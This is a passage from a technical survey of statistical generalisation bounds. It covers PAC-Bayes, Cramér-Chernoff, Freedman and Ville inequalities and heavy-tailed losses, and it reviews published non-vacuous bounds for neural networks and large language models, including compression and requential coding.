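The usual solution is to fix a list of values of λ, give each an equal share of δ, and use whichever turns out best. In this example the best λ lies between 0.02, for a divergence of zero, and 4, where the margin reaches 100 points. If neighbouring values differ by a factor of 1.1, 56 values cover this range. The union bound adds ln 56 ≈ 4 nats to the divergence. The best λ is within a factor of √1.1 of a listed value, and using that value instead widens the margin by at most another 0.1%.

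The number of values of λ grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and the smallest. As van Erven shows for Hoeffding's and Bernstein's versions, this ratio need only grow like √n, so the added term is of order ln ln n nats.

### Splitting by the size of the divergence

To design a grid, one needs to know roughly where the best λ will be, and for a general ψ there may be no formula for it. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid this by dividing up the possible values of the divergence instead. For each whole number k from 1 to n, let λₖ be the best λ for a divergence of exactly k nats. These n values don't depend on the data, so the fixed-λ bound holds for all of them together if each has a failure probability of δ/n. After training, round KL(Q‖P) up to the next whole number k and use λₖ. Rounding adds at most 1, so for every Q with a divergence of at most n,

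L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + inf over λ > 0 of [ψ(λ)/λ + (KL(Q‖P) + 1 + ln(n/δ))/(λn)].

This is the Cramér-Chernoff margin for one predictor, with KL(Q‖P) + 1 + ln n added to ln(1/δ). Taking the infimum is now valid and does not require solving for λₖ in closed form.

Splitting at powers of e instead of whole numbers leaves only about 2 + ln n cases, so the union bound's added term shrinks to order ln ln n. But rounding up may then multiply the divergence by e. A third option sets no upper limit on the divergence and gives case k a share of δ proportional to 1/k². This adds about 2 ln(KL(Q‖P) + 1) + 1.5 nats, whatever n is.

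The table gives the margins in percentage points for 60,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05.

| Way of choosing λ | KL = 5 | KL = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Best λ, if known in advance | 0.82 | 6.47 |
| Grid of 56 values | 1.00 | 6.51 |
| Split at whole numbers | 1.29 | 6.55 |
| Split at powers of e | 1.26 | 10.66 |
| Split with shares 1/k² | 1.04 | 6.56 |

The grid gives the smallest margin here because Hoeffding's version has a simple formula for the best λ. Splitting by divergence gives a slightly larger margin, but it works the same way for any ψ. The ln ln n version is not the best of the three splits in either column, despite its better dependence on n.

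### The Cramér transform inside the bound

Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, optimise λ exactly without a union bound. They give each predictor its own function

ψ_h(λ) = ln E[e^(λ(L(h) − ℓ(h, z)))],

with Cramér transform ψ_h*. Write G(h) = L(h) − L̂(h) for the gap. The Cramér-Chernoff bound P(G(h) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−nψ_h*(t)) can be restated as

P(nψ_h*(G(h)) ≥ c) ≤ e^(−c) for every c ≥ 0.

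For every predictor h and every loss distribution, nψ_h*(G(h)) therefore has a tail no heavier than that of an exponential variable X with mean 1.

The PAC-Bayes proof needs the mean of an exponential. The mean of e^X is infinite, but shrinking the exponent slightly makes it finite: E[e^((1 − 1/n)X)] = n. So E[e^((n − 1)ψ_h*(G(h)))] ≤ n, and Markov's inequality and the change of measure give, with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q,

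E_Q[ψ_h*(G(h))] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1).

By definition, ψ_h*(G(h)) is at least λG(h) − ψ_h(λ) for every λ. Averaging over Q and rearranging gives

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + inf over λ > 0 of [E_Q[ψ_h(λ)]/λ + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(λ(n − 1))].

For the zero-one loss, the same argument gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, except that ln(n/δ)/(n − 1) replaces Maurer's smaller ln(2√n/δ)/n.

The larger benefit is the average E_Q[ψ_h(λ)]. A single ψ for the whole class has to cover its worst member. Casado and colleagues trained the same image classifier, InceptionV3, in several ways on CIFAR-10 and measured the variance of its log-loss on test data. The variance was 3.6 after ordinary training, 2.2 with a penalty on large weights, and 12.6 after training on shuffled labels. All these networks belong to one class, but a sensible posterior gives the last kind almost no weight. If predictor h is sub-Gaussian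 with variance proxy v(h), the margin is

√(2E_Q[v(h)](KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)),

so only the predictors that Q uses matter.

This also changes the best posterior, which for a fixed λ is proportional to P(h)e^(−(n − 1)(λL̂(h) + ψ_h(λ))). Of two predictors with equal prior weight and training loss, the one with the more variable loss therefore gets less weight. Under suitable assumptions about the loss, ψ_h(λ) is at most a constant times λ² times the squared length of the weight vector, and replacing ψ_h(λ) with this bound gives the familiar penalty on large weights. Computing a guarantee requires a valid upper bound on ψ_h, because the true ψ_h depends on the unknown distribution.

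For unbounded losses, Lemire Paquin and colleagues take a less effective approach, letting the range vary between predictors in the older fixed-λ bound. If the losses of h lie in an interval of length r(h), their bound contains ln E_P[e^(nλ²r(h)²/8)]. Predictors with wide ranges can dominate this exponential average under the prior P, even if Q gives them no weight.

### Losses without an upper limit

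The squared error in regression and the log-loss in classification are unbounded. If the loss is sub-gamma, its ψ gives a margin of √(2vK) + cK, where K is the sum of the divergence and confidence terms, divided by n. But if the loss is non-negative, a much weaker assumption is enough, because an upper bound on the risk only has to rule out an empirical risk far below the true risk.

Very large losses push the empirical risk up. They can make it too low only by failing to appear in the sample. In the proof, this asymmetry shows up as the sign of the exponent: e^(−λℓ) lies between 0 and 1 however large the loss is. The inequality e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2, familiar from the Bernstein-type bounds, holds for every u ≥ 0, so if m₂ is the expected squared loss of h,

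E[e^(−λℓ(h, z))] ≤ 1 − λL(h) + λ²m₂/2 ≤ e^(−λL(h) + λ²m₂/2).

Hence ψ_h(λ) ≤ λ²m₂/2, and the margin of √(2m₂ ln(1/δ)/n) from the section on Bernstein-type inequalities holds without any upper limit on the loss.

The Cramér-Chernoff method gives only the trivial bound for the upper tail of the Pareto variable from the second section, but the lower tail has a useful bound. The variable's second moment is 3, so the probability that the average of n examples falls below the mean by at least t is at most e^(−nt²/6). For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.134, slightly worse than Chebyshev's 0.122. A union bound over a million predictors requires δ = 0.00000005, which raises this margin to 0.32 and Chebyshev's to 122.

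*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) puts this ψ into the fixed-λ PAC-Bayes bound, with m₂ as the largest expected squared loss in the class. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) also restricts only this tail, by requiring ψ_h(λ) ≤ Kλ² for λ in an interval that can exclude values near zero. K must be at least half the variance if the interval starts at zero, but it can be smaller if the interval starts further out. For an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1, K must be at least 0.5 if the interval starts at zero, but 0.31 is enough if it starts at 1.

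Even the second moment can be infinite. For 1 < p ≤ 2 and u ≥ 0, e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p. If m_p is the expected p-th power of the loss, the same steps give a margin of at most

2m_p^(1/p) (ln(1/δ)/n)^((p − 1)/p).

With p = 1.5, for example, the margin shrinks like n^(−1/3). *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) extends this to the largest gap in a countable class. Its bound combines the Rademacher complexity with a confidence term of the same order in δ, in which m_p is the largest p-th moment in the class.

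All of these bounds require an upper limit on a moment, and we cannot get one from the sample without further assumptions. For example, a loss of 1,000,000 that occurs once in a billion examples adds 1,000 to the second moment, but almost no sample of ordinary size contains it.

### Capping large losses

If the loss ℓ has a finite moment m_p = E[ℓ^p] for some p > 2, capping the loss can give a faster rate. Pierre Alquier proposed this method in 2006. It splits the loss into min(ℓ, T) and the excess above a threshold T. The first part lies between 0 and T, so any bound for bounded losses applies to it after rescaling. The expected excess is the integral of P(ℓ > t) from T to infinity. By Markov's inequality, P(ℓ > t) ≤ m_p/t^p, so the expected excess is at most m_p/((p − 1)T^(p − 1)).

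For the capped part, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a bound from the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, it is L(Q) ≤ 1.39L̂(Q) + 2K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. Rescaling to [0, T] turns 2K into 2KT. Raising T increases this term and lowers the expected excess, and the best T is of order (m_p/K)^(1/p). The sum of the two terms is then of order m_p^(1/p)K^((p − 1)/p). Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) point out in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* that, for a fixed divergence, this is roughly 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n for large p. They also propose setting losses above T to zero instead of capping them, but their formula for the remaining part omits T × P(ℓ > T). Restoring this term changes the constants but not the rate.

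Capping gives a faster rate but multiplies the training loss by 1.39, so it helps only when that loss is small. Suppose there are 60,000 examples, the divergence is 500 nats and the fourth moment is at most 1, so the second moment is also at most 1. If the average training loss is 0.1, capping bounds the risk by 0.20 and the second-moment bound is 0.23. If the training loss is 0.3, capping gives 0.48 and the second-moment bound is 0.43.

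### Dependent examples and Freedman's inequality

Suppose the examples z₁, z₂, … arrive in order and each may depend on the earlier ones, like daily weather records. For a fixed predictor h, let μᵢ be the expected loss on zᵢ given all earlier examples, and let Dᵢ = μᵢ − ℓ(h, zᵢ). These are martingale differences, and the proof of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality showed how to bound their moment generating functions one at a time. To get more out of that argument, keep the whole product. If ψᵢ(λ) bounds ln E[e^(λDᵢ)] given the earlier examples, let

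M_t = e^(λ(D₁ + … + D_t) − ψ₁(λ) − … − ψ_t(λ)), with M₀ = 1.

Given the past, the expected value of M_t is at most M_(t−1). A process with this property is a supermartingale. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is the standard example.

Ville's inequality (1939) extends Markov's inequality to the whole path of a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1:

P(M_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

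To prove it, we freeze the process the first time it reaches 1/δ. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, so its mean never exceeds 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability that it has reached 1/δ by any given time is at most δ. Letting that time go to infinity gives the result. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 krone and plays unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 kroner.

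The functions ψᵢ may depend on the past, which makes it possible to use the variance. Suppose no Dᵢ exceeds b, let S_t = D₁ + … + D_t, and let V_t be the sum of the variances of D₁, …, D_t, each calculated given the earlier examples. Bennett's bound on ψ holds at each step, so e^(λS_t − g(λ)V_t) is a supermartingale, where g(λ) = (e^(λb) − λb − 1)/b². If S_t ≥ s and V_t ≤ v at some time t, the supermartingale is at least e^(λs − g(λ)v) at that time. Ville's inequality and the choice of λ from Bernstein's inequality then give Freedman's inequality:

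P(S_t ≥ s and V_t ≤ v for some t) ≤ exp(−s²/(2(v + bs/3))).

If a classifier's conditional error rate never exceeds 2%, V_t is at most 196 over 10,000 examples. By Freedman's inequality with δ = 0.05, the average conditional risk then exceeds the observed error rate by at most 0.35 percentage points, compared with 1.22 points under the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. V_t is rarely known, so an empirical version of Freedman's inequality is often more useful. The next section describes one for language models.

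### Bounds valid at every sample size

Someone who tests a classifier might compute the bound after every example and stop once it looks good. An ordinary bound doesn't cover this, because it holds with probability 1 − δ at one sample size fixed in advance. Ville's inequality covers all times at once. For losses between 0 and 1 it shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t the average conditional risk exceeds the observed average loss by at most

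λ/8 + ln(1/δ)/(λt).

*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) extends this to posteriors. Each predictor has its own supermartingale, and their average under the prior is also a supermartingale. The earlier PAC-Bayes proof then works with Ville's inequality in place of Markov's, and ln(1/δ) becomes KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). The learner may change Q after every example. At the sample size for which λ was chosen, the bound is exactly as tight as the ordinary one.

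At other sizes it is looser, and since λ/8 does not depend on t, the margin never falls below that. One remedy is to average the supermartingales over λ as well, with normal weights of mean zero and variance β. For losses between 0 and 1 and s = 1 + βt/4, this gives a margin of

(1/t) √((s/β)(2KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln(1/δ) + ln s)).

(Chugg and colleagues print this formula without the two factors of 2, but the integral over λ requires them.) A simpler method that works for any bound is to give each sample size t a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²) and use the union bound.

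The table compares the margins, in percentage points, for one predictor and δ = 0.05. The single λ is the best one for 1,000 examples, and β is 0.032.

| Examples seen | Hoeffding, this size only | Union bound over sizes | Ville, single λ | Ville, averaged over λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

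For a single predictor, Ville's inequality is clearly better than the union bound. In PAC-Bayes bounds the difference is often small, because the union bound adds only about 2 ln t nats to a divergence that may be in the thousands. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of supermartingales is that they allow dependent examples.

*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) combines Ville's inequality with a grid of λ values for sub-gamma variables. The grid halves λ repeatedly, and the j-th value, counting from zero, gets a share of δ proportional to 1/(j + 1)². A sample of size t needs λ of order 1/√t, so a million examples need about ten halvings. At the tenth halving, the smaller share of δ adds only about 5.3 nats to ln(1/δ), and this addition grows like ln ln t.

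The kl bound requires a different argument, because the exponential of n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) is not a supermartingale. Chugg and colleagues handle such bounds with an argument that runs backwards, from large samples to small ones. Their version for all sample sizes loses a constant factor and a term of order ln ln n, and it requires exchangeable examples, whose joint distribution does not depend on their order. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report that Jang and colleagues (2023) obtained a better result with a method based on betting. It proves the PAC-Bayes-kl bound for all n at once, with ln(√(π(n + 1))/δ) in place of Maurer's ln(2√n/δ). The new term is smaller for n ≥ 4, so the bound is tighter even though it holds at every sample size simultaneously.

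### When the new data follow another distribution

For bounded losses, the supermartingale bounds hold however the examples depend on one another. But they bound the average of μ₁, …, μ_t, where μᵢ is the expected loss on the i-th example given the earlier ones. Suppose the first example is random and all later ones are copies of it. From the second example on, μᵢ equals the observed loss, so the bound holds but gives almost no information about the loss on other examples. Chugg and colleagues warn that the bounds may be meaningless for badly behaved data.

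The average can also hide a change in risk. If a classifier's error rate is 2% for 9,000 examples and then jumps to 20% for the next 1,000, the average conditional risk is 3.8%. A bound slightly above 3.8% holds for that average, but it is far below the risk on the next example if the error rate stays at 20%.

The same problem arises when a predictor trained on independent examples is used in a new setting, as when the language model in the first section moved from newspaper text to Twitter. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give the medical example that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen levels than people at sea level.

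If the new distribution D′ is close to the old distribution D, the change-of-measure inequality still gives a bound. Applied to examples instead of predictors, with Hoeffding's lemma, it shows that for losses between 0 and 1

L′(h) ≤ L(h) + √(KL(D′‖D)/2),

where L′(h) is the risk under D′. A divergence of 0.1 nats per example allows the risk to rise by 22 percentage points. The binary kl is more precise for rare errors, but it still allows a true error of 2% to become 10.9%. Collecting more examples from D does not reduce this term, and a sample from D alone cannot show how large KL(D′‖D) is.

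## What the bounds certify for neural networks and language models

By the 2010s, image classifiers often had more adjustable weights than training examples. Bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous for such networks, yet the networks made few errors on new images. Two papers argued that better constants alone would not fix this. Other researchers computed non-vacuous bounds, first for small networks and then for language models with billions of weights.

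### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. Standard image networks still reached zero training error, but they misclassified 90% of new images, as random guessing among the ten classes would. With the true labels, the best of these networks misclassified 11% to 14% of new images.

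This rules out any useful bound whose margin depends only on the class of networks, the training images and the sample size. All three are the same for true and random labels, and with random labels the margin must be at least 90 percentage points. The Rademacher bound is therefore vacuous for these networks. Bounds from uniform stability are vacuous too, because the expected gap is at most the stability parameter γ for every distribution, including one with random labels, so γ is at least 0.9.

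The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on which network training produced, such as the Occam bound. Fifty thousand random labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them needs a description at least that long on average. The Occam margin is then 107 points, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on the true labels might have a much shorter description, but that has to be tested empirically.

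### The case against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) made a stronger objection in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*. They showed that uniform convergence can fail even when the class is shrunk as far as possible, to the predictors that the algorithm returns on typical samples.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal, which determines the label, and a long vector of random noise. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, so the weights contain the signal and the noise of every training example. In high dimensions, the noise of a new example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the weights, so the signal determines the prediction and the classifier is almost always right.

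Reversing the noise vector of every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a sample exactly as probable as the original. The classifier gets all of the reversed examples wrong, because the stored noise now counts against the correct answer and outweighs the signal. A bound that holds for most samples, and for every predictor the algorithm returns, must therefore allow for a difference of nearly 1 between this classifier's risk and its empirical risk. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a wide neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

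This argument also applies to the Occam bound. The bound's two-sided form would have to hold for the classifier on the reversed sample too, so the margin must be close to 1 whatever code one chooses. But if we delete the weights on the noise, the remaining classifier has a short description and still has low risk. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) generalises this idea by applying uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate and separately bounding the difference in risk between the surrogate and the learned predictor. The method works on an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The objection is therefore serious for bounds on the exact network that training returns, but it does not rule out bounds on a modified one.

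### The first non-vacuous bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, computed a generalisation bound for a randomised neural network. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights. After ordinary training, they replaced each weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the means and variances to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior centred on the random initial weights.

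The KL divergence from prior to posterior was 5,144 nats. The randomised network had a training error of 2.8% and a test error of 3.4%, and the bound was 16.1%. The same procedure with random labels gave a divergence of 201,131 nats and a bound above 100%. This bound therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which a bound based only on the hypothesis class cannot do.

Harder tasks gave weaker bounds. For all ten digits, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained a best bound of 31.5% with a prior that used no data. On CIFAR-10, their best bound was about 74%, for a network with roughly 10,000 weights, compared with 90% error for random guessing. Deeper networks gave vacuous bounds.

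Other researchers compressed the network and applied an Occam-type bound to the result. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They pruned and quantised a network until its effective size was about 350 kilobytes, and bounded its error by 96.5%. This bound was barely non-vacuous, since random guessing has an error of 99.9%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, which leaves fewer numbers to encode. This lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5% and gave a bound of 58% on CIFAR-10.

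### Documents and tokens

For language models, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as an example. The tokens in a text depend on one another, so an Occam bound for independent examples has to count whole documents. OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, has about 8 million documents and 9 billion tokens. A model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, takes 344 million nats to describe at 4 bits per parameter. The square root in the Occam bound is then 4.6 if we count documents and 0.14 if we count tokens. The margin is this square root times the range of the loss, which is more than 10 nats per token, so counting documents gives a vacuous bound.

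Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one sample and compressed the model much more, by a factor of over 100. For a model of this size, they bounded the expected loss by about 8.4 nats per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, describe the compression as severe enough to cripple the model.

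Later in 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues switched to treating tokens as the data points in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They took the tokens in order and used the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

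A per-token bound is a weaker guarantee than a per-document bound because it doesn't cover the loss on new documents. It covers only how well the model would predict a freshly drawn next token at each position in the training text, given the text before it.

### An empirical Freedman inequality

Let C be the sum of the model's code length in nats and a small confidence term, divided by the number D of training tokens. If the loss has range Δ, the Azuma-Hoeffding margin is Δ√(C/2). Finzi and colleagues reduced the main term to ΔC, which is smaller whenever C is below 1/2.

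Freedman's inequality, the version of Bernstein's for dependent terms, would do this if we knew the variance of each token's loss given the preceding text. We don't, but we can compute a substitute from the model. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on the i-th token, and μᵢ its unknown expected value given the preceding text. Let yᵢ be the expected loss if the i-th token were drawn from the model's own distribution. We can compute yᵢ before seeing the token, and the proof works even if yᵢ differs from μᵢ.

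Let v(a) = a − ln(1 + a), which is close to a²/2 for small a, and set a = λ(yᵢ − ℓᵢ), with λ small enough that a is always above −1. Then

e^(λ(μᵢ − ℓᵢ) − v(a)) = e^(λ(μᵢ − yᵢ))(1 + a).

Given the context, the first factor on the right is fixed, and a has mean −λ(μᵢ − yᵢ). With m = λ(μᵢ − yᵢ), the expectation of the right side is e^m(1 − m), which is at most 1. The product of these terms over all tokens is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

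average of (μᵢ − ℓᵢ) ≤ (1/λ)[average of v(λ(yᵢ − ℓᵢ)) + ln(1/δ)/D].

Apart from λ and δ, everything on the right-hand side comes from the training text and the model. With yᵢ = 0, this is essentially the argument behind the unexpected Bernstein inequality. Subtracting the model's forecast instead makes the differences smaller.

To cover every model in a code, we divide δ among the models according to code length and among a finite grid of values of λ, which turns ln(1/δ)/D into C. Suppose no loss exceeds its forecast by more than Δ, and let s² be the average of (ℓᵢ − yᵢ)². Since v(a) ≤ a²/(1 + a), the right side is at most

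λs²/(1 − λΔ) + C/λ.

Substituting x = λ/(1 − λΔ), as we did to get the margin for sub-gamma variables, gives a smallest value of ΔC + 2s√C, apart from a small loss because λ must come from the grid. The range Δ now multiplies only C, and the coefficient of √C depends only on s, the typical size of the forecast error.

In practice, Finzi and colleagues minimise the original expression over the grid and write the result as ΔC + σ̂√C. The loss variation σ̂ is about a fifth of the simple limit 2s.

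### Making the loss bounded

The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. Finzi and colleagues therefore mix the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary V. With weight α on the uniform part, no token has a probability below α/|V|, so the loss never exceeds ln(|V|/α).

A larger α lowers this limit but worsens the predictions. The best compromise is roughly α = C/(1 + C), and with it the increase in training loss and the term ΔC together come to at most

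C ln|V| + √(2C).

This can change the model substantially. For C = 1/9 the best α is about 0.1, so the model that the guarantee covers would draw about one token in ten uniformly at random when generating text.

### A gap of about 1.8 nats

The full bound also includes the increase in training loss from rounding each parameter to b bits. A compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, has about 20 training tokens per parameter, so C is about b ln 2/20 at any model size. Finzi and colleagues give a rough estimate for b = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000, rounding C to 1/9 and ln|V| to 11.

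| Source of the gap | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | C ln\|V\| | 1.22 |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation | increase in training loss | 0.10 |
| Loss variation | σ̂√C | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2 nats per token, so the bound on the expected loss is about 3.8, well below the trivial level of about 11. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to guessing among 7 equally likely tokens, 3.8 nats to guessing among 45, and the trivial level to guessing among all 50,000. With the same C and a range of 11, the Azuma-Hoeffding margin would be 2.6 nats, compared with 1.22 for the term that replaces it.

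The measurements used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, quantised to 4 bits per parameter. This makes C 0.139, and the first two terms add up to 2.0 nats. These terms depend on the model only through C, so at a fixed number of bits per parameter they don't shrink as the models grow, but the other two terms do. According to the fitted curve, the loss variation falls from 0.39 at one billion parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion, and approaches 0.27. Finzi and colleagues left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to quantise properly.

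For the bound to improve much with scale, C has to fall. Finzi and colleagues argue that it does, using an estimate from prequential coding, in which sender and receiver train identical copies of a model while the sender transmits the training data. Their estimate of the information in the model grows roughly like the square root of the number of parameters. For all the Pythia models, however, it exceeds the size of the 4-bit code, and extrapolating the curves puts the crossover at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate also subtracts the code length of the data given the final model, and no actual code achieves the resulting length.

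### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced this estimate with a valid code. Like prequential coding, the new code describes how to train the model instead of listing its weights, so it need not get longer as the number of weights grows. It also avoids transmitting real text, most of which is unpredictable detail that the model never learns.

The code describes a student model. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained student and the same random number generator. The sender also has a teacher, typically a model of the same design that trains on real text. Each step then works as follows:

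1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text, which the receiver can regenerate.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on the chosen batch.

The receiver ends up with the trained student and never needs the teacher. If the teacher's distribution is Q and the student's is P, each number takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, using base-2 logarithms. When the two distributions agree, the first candidate will do and the message takes almost no bits.

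For example, if the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher 60%, the divergence is 0.03 bits per coin toss, whereas transmitting a particular sequence of tosses to the student would take one bit per toss. Each message has an overhead of only a few bits plus a logarithmic term, which is negligible for batches of more than 100,000 tokens.

Two refinements shorten the code. One averages the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that random fluctuations in them do not lengthen the code. The other periodically resets the teacher to a copy of the student and retrains it on real data until its loss returns to the teacher's previous level. The new teacher predicts as well as the old one and is usually closer to the student.

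Running the encoder on full batches would be impractical because the number of candidates it must search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead find the code length by sampling batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. This is enough for a generalisation bound, which requires a valid code but doesn't require anyone to transmit the model. They also show that the true length is unlikely to exceed the reported one by much. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate the excess at less than 1%, with 99% probability.

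They put the code length into Finzi and colleagues' bound and compared the result with the bound for an ideal 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy, which no real method achieves. For compute-optimal models, the requential bound was tighter, with a code of around one bit per parameter. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a loss variation of 0.3, the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 nats per token at one bit per parameter and 2.1 at four. Bits per parameter also fell as the models grew, so the largest terms in the bound shrank.

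The smallest reported gap, 0.26 nats, comes from a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters trained on OpenWebText. This model predicts single characters from a set of 96, so the trivial level is ln 96 ≈ 4.6 nats per character, and the 0.26 is not comparable with the 1.8 nats per token above. The same formula would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats per character at 4 bits per parameter. More than half of the 0.26 comes from the smoothing term √(2C), which Finzi and colleagues had already called pessimistic.

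We can also learn things from a code that follows training that we can't learn from the final weights. At a given loss, larger models had shorter codes despite having more parameters, and the codes for ensembles got shorter as the ensembles grew from one network to eight. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

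### Certifying whole answers

Next-token loss is a poor guide to whether a model solves a problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) instead bounds the accuracy of complete answers on new prompts. The training rewards the model for answers that a program accepts, such as code that passes a set of tests.

A language model samples its answers, so the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Zhu and colleagues treat this randomness as an input to the model. To choose each token, they add independent random noise to the model's scores and take the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the model's usual probabilities. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. Because the noise has the same distribution for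 every model, the Occam argument applies to the prompts and the noise together.

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, so the code only has to describe how training changed it. They trained a teacher model with few restrictions, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting only a small set of numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five levels. With about 450,000 training prompts, the bound's penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7 to 8 percentage points, which corresponds to a code of about a kilobyte.

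In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The proof requires that the original model not depend on the training prompts, so it doesn't apply if the pretraining data contained them, which is hard to check.

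### The model that the bound covers

All these guarantees apply to a modified model. Dziugaite and Roy certified a network with random weights, Finzi and colleagues certified a quantised and smoothed model, and Qiu and colleagues certified a smoothed student. In Zhu and colleagues' work, the teacher is more accurate than the student but has no certificate. Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that there is generally no guarantee on how the original model relates to the modified one, so a tight bound for the modified model may be uninformative about the original.

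Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, control this relation with extra unlabelled data. If the original classifier f errs and the surrogate h does not, the two must give different answers. Hence

L(f) ≤ L(h) + P(f and h disagree).

Any bound for h applies to the first term, and counting disagreements on fresh inputs bounds the second. These inputs don't need labels, because the count uses only the two predictions.

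One test used a ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. The bound on its error was 35.1% with a compressed surrogate and 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate. Part of the gap between the test error and these bounds comes from disagreement between the network and its surrogate. The bound on the compressed surrogate's own error was 20.2%.

For language models, the per-token bound is also limited to training contexts, which people wrote and the model trained on. When a model generates text, its context soon includes its own output, and the bound does not cover such contexts. Finzi and colleagues also note that the quality of generated text may matter more than prediction loss.

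### Comparison with held-out data

For a model fixed before anyone looks at the test data, the inequalities for a single predictor apply directly, without any penalty for the number of weights. The table compares published certificates with the kl bound that 10,000 test images would give at δ = 0.05, assuming the error rate in the last column. (The certificates have somewhat smaller failure probabilities, but this accounts for little of the difference.)

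| Predictor | Certificate | kl bound from test images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy's randomised network, two groups of digits | 16.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| A randomised network of García-Pérez and colleagues, ten digits | 33.5% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, PAC-Bayes surrogate of Bazinet and colleagues | 28.1% | 6.4% | 5.8% |

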